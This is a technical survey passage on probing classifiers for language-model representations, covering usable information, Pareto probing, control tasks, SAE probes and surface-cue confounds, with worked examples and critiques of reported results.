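Pimentel and colleagues then assume that the encoder never gives the same vector to two words in different contexts. This is plausible for BERT because, ignoring rounding, there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. Each vector then identifies its sentence, so some function, however complicated, recovers s from h. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(Y; s) ≤ I(Y; h), so the two quantities are equal and, under this assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text does.

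If encoders A and B both meet this assumption, they contain the same information about every property of the text, even if one of them is untrained. The difference between their probes' cross-entropies is then

(H(Y | s) + KL_A) − (H(Y | s) + KL_B) = KL_A − KL_B

The information terms cancel, leaving only how far each probe fell short of a perfect one. That shortfall depends on how hard the property was to learn from each encoder's vectors, so a researcher who compares two such encoders is still measuring ease of extraction, even with the strongest available probes.

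Some encoders violate the assumption. Averaging word vectors discards word order, and the first token's vector in a decoder-only model contains no information about the words after it. Encoders like these can differ in mutual information.

Pimentel and colleagues tested their approach in 11 languages. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For each comparison, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy. The table gives test cross-entropies in bits for four of the languages. In dependency labelling, the probe predicts the grammatical relation between two linked words.

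| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Dependency label: BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

BERT did better than fastText on dependency labels in all 11 languages, but on parts of speech in only five. If a BERT vector identifies the word, as assumed, it must contain at least as much information as the fastText vector. So in Turkish, the BERT probe's cross-entropy must have been at least 0.13 bits above the lowest possible value, ignoring chance variation in the test set. That error is nearly as large as BERT's lead in English, 0.16 bits, so even the best of 50 MLPs was too weak to measure differences of this size.

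Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal how much context matters for a task, which is a fact about language rather than about BERT. They recommend that future work rigorously define ease of extraction, which they say they do not attempt.

### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a definition. They start from a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that someone is able or willing to use. All linear probes on 768-number vectors form one family, for example. The usable information, which they call V-information, is

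I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

where H_V(Y | h) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach with the vectors, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without them. The family must be able to ignore its input. A linear probe does this by setting its weights to zero and using its offsets to predict how common each label is. A probe without offsets could then only give every label the same probability, so it doesn't qualify unless the labels are always equally common.

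In the agreement example, the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for MLPs with two hidden units. The two figures are equally correct because each measures what a different family of probes can extract. Whether the vectors contain agreement information therefore depends on which family the researcher specifies.

If the family V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information, so the strongest-probe position amounts to choosing this family. If V contains linear predictions of a number, all with the same fixed Gaussian spread, usable information is proportional to R² times the number's variance. The R² scores that Kutluozen and colleagues reported for object positions are therefore rescaled usable information for linear probes.

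Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information but lets a reader use what was already there. If a further layer computed a × b from the vectors in the agreement example, the information usable by linear probes would rise from 0 bits to 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, a highly nonlinear encoding with high mutual information but low usable information.

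Adding rules to a family can never raise its lowest possible cross-entropy, but it makes that value harder to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from the N examples used to fit the probe lies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true usable information. R_N is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise on N examples, and B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. For flexible families such as large MLPs, R_N is larger. An MLP that scores below a linear probe on new examples may therefore only have had too little data.

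The definition lets the researcher choose the family V, and that choice should depend on the claim. An engineer who plans to run a linear monitor on a model's activations needs the linear family. A researcher making a claim about what the next layer could extract needs a family that resembles that layer.

### Accuracy against complexity

A researcher who has no reason to prefer one family of probes can report results for many. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue that a good probe should be both accurate and simple, and that pursuing either aim alone leads to absurd results. They call a probe Pareto optimal if no competitor is both simpler and more accurate. For each encoder, these probes form a frontier on a plot of accuracy against complexity. The area under this frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number, but Pimentel and colleagues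 advise against reporting that number without the curve.

One study measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and grows with the size of the weights. For MLPs, it shuffled the training labels and measured how many of them the probe could memorise.

If only the probe's simplicity mattered, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging would be a "one-hot" representation, which only identifies the word. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot representations gave the highest accuracy among the simplest probes in all five languages tested. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, they and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity. The likely reason is that the word alone is usually enough to predict its tag. In English, looking up each word's label in a dictionary made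 from the training set was 86 percent accurate.

However, the experimental design may explain part of the one-hot result. Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe but kept the other representations frozen. Their penalty applied only to the probe's weights, so training could enlarge the vectors and shrink the weights without changing any prediction. The rank of the matrix doesn't depend on scale, but training can also arrange the vectors to suit a low-rank probe. The nuclear norm is a doubtful measure even for frozen encoders, because a probe on larger vectors needs smaller weights.

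The experiments with MLPs avoid that penalty. For tagging and dependency labelling, probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as the more complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that these tasks are too easy to reveal much, and recommend full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to recover the whole tree of links between words. There, accuracy did rise with complexity, and BERT had a clear lead in most languages. The table gives the hypervolumes:

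| Language | BERT | fastText | Random vector per word | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The exception, Marathi, has a very small corpus, with about 3,000 training words in the version that the mutual-information study used.

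A curve is more informative than a score from one arbitrary probe, and it shows whether an MLP's lead requires a large network or only a few hidden units. But the curve depends on how the researcher measures complexity, which Pimentel and colleagues call a very open problem. It also can't distinguish between the two explanations for an MLP's lead, since the two networks in the agreement example would have identical curves.

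### A probe and a parser with the same parameters

Probes of the same size and form can still be trained differently. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) changed only the training loss of the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to find parse trees in word vectors. The structural probe learns a matrix B and defines the distance between words i and j as the length of the vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ). Training adjusts B to make these distances match the number of steps between each pair of words in the correct tree.

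The competitor was a simple dependency parser with the same matrix and distance formula. Its loss is the total distance along the links of the correct tree, minus the total along the shortest tree that connects all the words. The loss is zero when the shortest tree is the correct one, even if the other distances are wrong. A follow-up, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), calls this parser the "perceptron probe" and says that probes differ from parsers mainly in what the researcher intends.

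Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages and scored them with two metrics from the original work:

- **UUAS** is the percentage of links in the correct tree that the predicted tree contains. The parser won in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 points in English.
- **DSpr** is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. The structural probe won in all nine.

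A probe can be perfect on UUAS and mediocre on DSpr. Suppose ten words form a chain, each linked to the next, and a probe assigns a distance of 1 to every linked pair and 1.4 to every other pair. The shortest tree is then the correct chain, so UUAS is 100 percent. But the probe assigns the same distance to words two steps apart and nine steps apart, so its rank correlation is only 0.70.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues checked this explanation by building a tree from each set of predicted distances and counting the steps between words in that tree. When they used these counts as the distances, the average difference in DSpr shrank to 0.0006 in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommend UUAS, because parsing researchers already understand it well.

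Each method did better on the metric closest to its own training loss, so a researcher who chose the metric after seeing the scores could have reported either method as better. Both methods use the same BERT vectors and differ only in their training loss, so the 11.1-point difference is not evidence of how much syntax BERT encodes.

### Sparse-autoencoder features against ordinary probes

A larger comparison of probes comes from research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's vector as a much longer one in which few numbers are nonzero. Researchers hope that these numbers, called latents, each correspond to one concept. If so, a probe that uses a few relevant latents might need less data or be less affected by label errors. Since the latents are a function of the original vector, they can't add information, but they could make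 the existing information easier to use. An SAE probe is much like an MLP whose hidden layer was trained in advance on unlabelled text.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with baseline probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They took the last token's vector from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. For the baselines, they applied five methods to the original vectors: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs. They chose from ten settings for each method.

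With several SAE probes and five baselines, picking the winner by test score would favour whichever side had more entries. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation AUROC and then uses it on new data. If P is the set of baselines, the value of SAE probes is

AUROC(P with SAE probes) − AUROC(P alone)

where each term is the test score of the method that did best in validation. This rule needs validation data that resemble the test data. Where they didn't, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

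| Regime | Range tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Validation choice | Slight loss from adding SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Validation choice | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | Validation choice | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Direct | No meaningful gain |
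| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test prompts | Direct | Logistic regression better overall |

In the standard regime, the rule selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding candidates can by itself lower the test score, because one may do well in validation by luck. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline without using the rule, the SAE probe still did worse on average. They had also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which should, if anything, have favoured the SAE probes. On very small datasets, many methods had perfect validation scores and the rule broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so those results depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

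In one of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. It responded more to the English phrase than to the concept.

A single latent did better than the baselines on a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of them wrongly. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on the correct labels for 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted 25 percent of the original labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the latent and logistic regression had about the same accuracy over all the examples, so the latent must have done worse on the rest.

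The conclusion about SAE probes changed with the baseline. Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They had taken each latent's maximum over all tokens of the prompt, and had done the same with each number of the original vectors, which works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 randomly chosen datasets, this time with a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. It scores a prompt as

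Σ wₜ (hₜ · v), with weights w = softmax(h₁ · q, h₂ · q, …)

where hₜ is the vector of token t, and the probe learns both q, which sets the weights, and v, which does the classifying.

| SAE probe | Baselines | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or learned weights | 8.7% |

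The comparison in the middle row is confounded because the SAE probe reads the whole prompt and the baselines read only the last token. When the baselines could also read every token, the SAE probes lost more than half of their wins. The win counts may be small. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of datasets out of 60, but all three fit 46 datasets, with 1, 9 and 4 wins.

SAE probes might still improve with more work. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary probes when they use every latent, combine latents across tokens and reduce each latent to on or off. However, the ordinary probes in that comparison read only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the on/off step made SAE probes worse, but they didn't train probes on all the latents at once. So nobody in this exchange has tested the all-latent version against a baseline that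 reads the whole prompt.

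## Control tasks and what a probe can memorise

A word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech. In Zhang and Bowman's data, giving each word its most common tag was right 89.9 percent of the time. A probe that tags 97 percent of words correctly may therefore have learned little more than how to recognise words, and an MLP can memorise more words than a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises.

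### A random tag for every word

A word type is a distinct word, such as "run", and a token is one occurrence of it. Hewitt and Liang used newspaper text labelled with 45 part-of-speech tags and built the control task in four steps:

1. List every word type in the text.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with each tag as likely as it is in the real data.
3. Give that tag to every token of the type, in the training and evaluation sets alike.
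4. Train a new probe of the same form, on the same vectors, to predict the random tags.

If "run" is randomly assigned the tag for plural nouns, it has that tag in both "they run" and "a run of luck". "Walk" might be assigned the tag for commas, so one word's grammar or meaning doesn't help the probe predict another word's tag. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that are not in the training set, which limits the accuracy it can reach on the control task.

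The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

R(T, E, f) − R(T_c, E, f)

where T_c is the control task for T. High selectivity means that the probe predicts real tags much better than it memorises random ones.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for predicting each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. Because sentences differ in length, they gave each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word or the last word. Memorising one of three rules differs from memorising one of 45 tags, so selectivity can't be compared across the two tasks.

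### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo's first layer

ELMo has two trained LSTM layers on top of word vectors computed from spelling. Hewitt and Liang compared restricted and unrestricted probes on the lower LSTM layer. Their standard MLP had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Probe | Restriction | Tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
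| Linear | Weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP | 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Without restrictions, the MLP is 0.1 points better than the linear probe at tagging and 21.6 points better at memorising random tags, though the linear probe also memorises many of them. The MLP's lead in tagging could easily come from its greater capacity, so it is poor evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly.

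Limiting the linear probe's matrix to rank ten, or the MLP's hidden layer to ten units, raised selectivity with almost no loss of tagging accuracy. (The restricted MLP has ten hidden units in the results table but 45 in a passage of the text.) If ten is correct, the two restricted probes have the same number of weights, and the MLP's nonlinear step alone accounts for its 16.6 points of extra control accuracy.

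Training on 400 or 4,000 sentences instead of about 40,000 also made the tagging probes more selective, but it greatly reduced accuracy at finding grammatical parents. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked only within a narrow range of strengths. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging.

Dropout was the most common restriction in earlier probing work, yet it slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity on tagging. One likely reason is that dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, or learning patterns that hold only in the training set. The random tags stay the same in the evaluation set, so a probe that memorises them isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

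Dropout did help the simpler probes. It raised the linear probe's selectivity on tagging by 3.8 points. To find grammatical parents, Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix. Dropout of 40 percent raised its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, whereas the weight decay they chose gave only 7.9. Their warning about dropout therefore applies to MLPs rather than to probes in general.

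### Does ELMo's first layer represent parts of speech better?

Several studies had found that probes tag more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. It is tempting to conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained encoder, in which an LSTM with random weights processes ELMo's trained word vectors. The control accuracies in this table follow from the accuracies and selectivities they report:

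| Encoder | Linear: tagging | Control | Selectivity | MLP: tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The comparison between the two ELMo layers keeps the task and the probe the same, but words may be easier to recognise from one layer than from the other. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, and the linear probe memorises random tags 6.0 points better from it. Since recognising words also helps with real tags, it could explain layer 1's lead of 0.6 points without any difference in how the layers represent parts of speech.

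The change in selectivity is a difference of differences:

(96.6 − 65.2) − (97.2 − 71.2) = (96.6 − 97.2) − (65.2 − 71.2) = −0.6 + 6.0 = 5.4

Comparing selectivity between layers has the same form as comparing gains across two tasks, with the control task as the second task. Layer 2 is more selective only because its control accuracy is lower. The probe's accuracy is lower on both tasks at layer 2, but it drops much more on the control task, which requires memorising.

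That pattern depends on the scale. From layer 1 to layer 2, errors on real tags rise from 2.8 to 3.4 percent, and errors on random tags rise from 28.8 to 34.8 percent. Both are relative increases of about 21 percent, so layer 2 has no advantage on this measure. The 5.4-point difference is therefore weak evidence that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

The comparison with the untrained encoder is more convincing. A linear probe makes slightly fewer tagging errors from layer 2 than from the untrained encoder (3.4 against 3.7 percent), even though its control-task accuracy is 10.5 points lower. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must rely on something the network learned in training. Tagging accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 learned almost nothing about parts of speech, since its lead is only 0.3 points with the linear probe and it trails by 0.1 with an MLP. Their inference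 is plausible, but the control task only tests whether the probe can identify the exact word. A vector could lose the difference between "walked" and "talked" but keep the ending "-ed", which helps the probe predict real tags but not random ones.

Selectivity can also fall when a representation gains information. Suppose a researcher appends a code for the word's identity to every layer 2 vector. The vectors would lose no information about parts of speech, and a linear probe could ignore the addition. But control accuracy would rise towards its ceiling, so selectivity would drop sharply. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that parts of speech are missing or badly represented.

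The result for grammatical parents is less clear. Hewitt and Liang write that every kind of probe was more selective on layer 2, but their bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. It was also 5.2 points less accurate on layer 2.

Which layer is better depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A linear probe tags ordinary text slightly more accurately from layer 1, but its score on layer 2 depends less on recognising words. To find out which layer holds more information about parts of speech beyond what the word itself reveals, she could score the probes only on words that take several tags, or on words absent from the training set.

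### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline but object that the control task doesn't resemble a language task, because it removes ambiguity. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random tag. A lookup table with no trained weights can therefore solve the task as well as anything can, by returning the tag seen in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. If 3 percent of tokens are new words and the most common tag covers 13 percent of those (both figures invented), the table is right 97.4 percent of the time.

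They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since people learn the words of a language largely by memory. Rewarding high selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. This is a convincing objection to choosing a probe by selectivity alone, but a weaker one to using control accuracy to interpret a score, because the researcher still needs to know whether a score of 97 percent could come from recognising words.

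The two groups also disagree about what the MLP's mistakes mean. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They suspect that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined the two itself. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead anyone about the encoder because it makes fewer mistakes overall. Neither group tested its explanation. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate overall, so the linear probe could still be the better guide on particular tags.

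Behind these disputes is the question of whether "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" are different explanations of a high score. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between them a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend it by rearranging the formula for a probe's cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; h) + KL

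The task fixes H(Y). Cross-entropy can be low because I(Y; h) is high, meaning the vectors contain much information about the label, or because the KL is low, meaning the probe's predictions are close to the best possible.

Both sides accept the formula, and both explanations can be true at once. If two probes use the same representation, I(Y; h) is the same and only the KL term can differ, but if they use different representations, either term can differ. Researchers comparing encoders therefore have good reason to distinguish the two explanations, even though a better probe always gives a better estimate of the information.

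### Changing the vectors instead of the labels

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions. A control task keeps the vectors and randomises the labels, whereas a control function keeps the labels and replaces each vector h with a simpler one, c(h). They replaced BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a vector for the word alone, either from fastText or a one-hot vector. The information gain is

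G = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h)) = H(Y | c(h)) − H(Y | h)

It measures how much BERT's vector reveals about the label beyond what the word reveals. The researcher estimates it by training a probe on each kind of vector and subtracting one cross-entropy from the other. The estimates in bits for two of the 11 languages are:

| Language | Task | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Part of speech | 0.16 | 0.41 |
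| English | Dependency label | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Turkish | Part of speech | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Turkish | Dependency label | 0.05 | 0.89 |

The true gain can't be negative. The −0.13 for Turkish is the estimation error discussed earlier, which arose because the probe on BERT was too weak.

The gap between the columns has a similar cause. If fastText gives every word a different vector, then fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word exactly, so they carry the same information and the two true gains are equal. In practice, a probe learns much less from one-hot vectors, partly because they provide no information about words missing from the training set. The choice of control function changes the estimated gain by 0.25 to 0.84 bits, so researchers who report a gain need to name the control.

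Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and information gain nearly coincide. They measure both in cross-entropy, as the control probe's value minus the real probe's. For the control task, the difference is

I(Y; h) + (KL_c − KL) + a constant

where KL_c is the control probe's distance from perfect predictions. For the control function it is

G + (KL_c − KL)

The error in each estimate is the difference between two such distances. If the randomisation is perfect and the probe fits the real task equally well in both experiments, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

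Perfect randomisation is a strong assumption because it requires the control labels to be independent of the vectors, in which case no probe could do better than guess them. But in Hewitt and Liang's task, the word can be recovered from the vector and determines the random tag, so a linear probe reaches 71.2 percent accuracy. The control functions that Pimentel and colleagues used aren't random either, since they preserve the word. The proof therefore applies to idealised versions of both methods.

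Zhu and Rudzicz also trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings and ranked the settings by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They describe this as high agreement, because measuring the same criterion in accuracy and in cross-entropy gives rankings that correlate at only 0.06 to 0.18. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that changing the criterion alters the ranking about as much as changing the metric does, and that both alter it a great deal. Many of the settings may have been nearly tied, which would lower all the correlations.

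### Control accuracy depends on the encoder too

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same whichever network the vectors came from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this with GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights.

They compared a linear probe, an MLP probe and a method of their own, in which GPT-2 itself predicts the label as the next token after the sentence and the word in question. For tagging, they train only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text, and leave GPT-2's weights alone. The table gives accuracies on real tags and on one random tag per word:

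| Method | GPT-2: tagging | Control | Selectivity | Random copy: tagging | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy falls for every method when the network's weights are random, by 13 points for the linear probe and by 67 for prompting. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the method can recognise words in the network as well as on how much the method can memorise.

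The choice of measure also changes which method looks best. Prompting ranks last on selectivity but first on the random copy, where a good method should find little, because it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6 percent). The linear probe looks better than the MLP on both measures, but it read only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP read a learned mixture of all the layers. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from which layers they read.

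In ELMo, by contrast, the untrained encoder had a higher control accuracy than the trained layers. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the LSTM above them, whereas Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2. In both experiments, control accuracy depended on the encoder.

The finding contradicts how Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks more than how they use them, since their account of the ELMo layers requires a probe to memorise more from one layer than from another. Some later work still relies on the description. For example, *Cosine Misleads*, a 2026 study of vision-language models, attributes above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity alone. That interpretation is safe only when all the probes being compared use the same vectors.

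### Word forms in Llama 3.1

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes predicted a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme, or base form ("walk" for "walked"). For the control, they assigned each word form one random label.

At the start of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe predicted English inflection with 91.2 percent accuracy but a selectivity of only 4.1 points. A quarter of the way through the network, accuracy was 97.1 percent and selectivity was 51.6 points. Control accuracy fell from 87.1 to 45.5 percent, while errors on real inflections dropped by two thirds. Unlike the change between ELMo's layers, this change holds on either scale. The six-point gain in accuracy does not show how much harder it had become to recognise the word.

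Comparing selectivity across models is riskier, because a wider linear probe can memorise more. At the start of the network, control accuracy was about 59 percent for BERT base and the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and 87 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096. This increase with width is consistent with Cover's counting result, though differences between the models' tokenisers may contribute. Low selectivity in a wide model may therefore reflect the size of the probe.

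For lexemes, selectivity stayed low throughout, and Li and Subramani take this as a sign that high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. The control task isn't well suited to that conclusion, because a probe has to identify a word almost as precisely to name its base form as it does to complete the control task. Its scores on the two tasks would be close even if the encoder stored base forms perfectly.

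On average, linear probes were more selective than MLPs with 64 hidden units, as they were on ELMo. But in Turkish, MLPs were more selective on several models.

### When the label belongs to a sentence

Control tasks work for word-level properties because the same words occur in both the training and the evaluation data. Whole sentences rarely recur. If every sentence receives its own random label, memorising the training sentences doesn't help with new ones, and even a probe with unlimited memory can only perform at chance. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus chance accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks simply as random labels on inputs, which omits the repetition that makes them informative.

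Random labels can still reveal faults in an experiment. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), every input is a sequence with one label per step, and the control probes train on labels from a different sequence. On parity, a task with two labels, their average accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 percent. This result makes a leak between training and test data unlikely, but it doesn't measure how much the probes could memorise.

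A control of this kind can also show that a high score is misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports MLP probes on an object-colour task with about eight possible answers. For one Llama model, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten predictions 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for the control probe. The same happened in all six models, so the high scores were not evidence that the models' vectors encoded the answers. The results don't prove that the information was absent either, because a control score that high leaves little room for a real effect to show.

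To measure memorising at the level of sentences or longer texts, the researcher needs to find something that recurs and randomise the labels over it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* for two language models that reason step by step. They copied the vector of each token in the reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe then predicted this outcome from the vector. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position.

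They therefore built two controls. In one, every position has a fixed random label, just as every word type does in Hewitt and Liang's task. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate and nothing else. The table gives AUROC times 100, averaged over 25 tasks:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 83.6 | 79.6 |
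| One random label per position | 61.5 | 59.9 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 55.2 | 53.2 |

The probes can identify positions to some extent, but using each position's success rate brings them only 3 to 5 points above guessing, so position explains little of the real score. The shuffled control is more useful here because it measures how much the actual shortcut helps, while the random-label control measures only whether the probe could identify positions. On one task, judging causes with Qwen, the real probe scored 52.4, below the random-label control.

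Researchers can also change the data split so that patterns that recur in training are missing from the test. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed language models for properties of a story, such as whether a character acted intentionally. They wrote many of the stories from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, so a probe could learn to associate a template with a label. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, which makes memorised templates much less useful. This split limits the benefit of memorising but doesn't measure it. To measure it, a researcher could give each template one random label and test the probe on new stories from the same templates.

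## Surface cues and correlated properties in a fixed task

Both configurations in a controlled comparison use the same dataset, but a flaw in it cancels out of the difference between their scores only if it affects both scores equally, which depends on the encoders.

Suppose a hospital wants a probe that separates urgent patient messages from the rest. In its labelled data, most urgent messages are about treatment and most others are about appointments, so the topic alone gives the right label for 90 percent of messages. Topic is then a surface cue, meaning a property that predicts the label in this dataset but is not the target property.

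Let a probe read two yes-or-no signals from each vector, one for topic and one for urgency, with independent errors. If it reads the topic with accuracy a, the topic signal gives the right label with probability

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

With two such signals, the most accurate rule follows the more reliable one. Here are two invented encoders:

| Accuracy | Encoder A | Encoder B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
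| Reading the topic | 100 | 70 | +30 |
| Reading urgency itself | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Score on the hospital's data | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| Score on data where topic and urgency are unrelated | 60 | 80 | −20 |

On the hospital's data, the probe on encoder A relies on topic and scores 90. A probe on encoder B would score only 66 by relying on topic, so it relies on urgency instead and scores 80. Encoder A scores higher on the "urgency" task because it preserves topic better than B does.

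If B also revealed the topic perfectly, both encoders would score 90. A's false lead would disappear, but the scores would no longer show B's real advantage of 20 points. The cue's effect can cancel out of the comparison only if both encoders reveal the cue equally well, and even then it can hide a real difference.

Word identity can play the same role as topic, as it may have done in the comparison of ELMo's layers.

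### Separate topics and matched pairs

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *CG-Probes*, which uses 79,658 Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website. With oncologists, they defined three scales from 0 to 2: medical urgency, psychological urgency, and topic sensitivity, which grades how distressing a subject is regardless of tone. Queries about liver metastases differ from queries about parking on all three scales, so a probe could predict the grades from the topic alone.

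They grouped the queries into topic clusters and put each cluster in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Memorising that a particular topic is urgent therefore doesn't help a probe on the test set. But a test cluster about lung metastases would still resemble a training cluster about liver metastases, so the probe can still use a general link between illness and urgency. Splits by word have the same limit, because endings such as "-ed" recur in new words.

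Matched pairs break the link itself. Řeháček and colleagues paired low-grade queries with high-grade ones on the same topic and computed the direction

w = average of (h_high − h_low)

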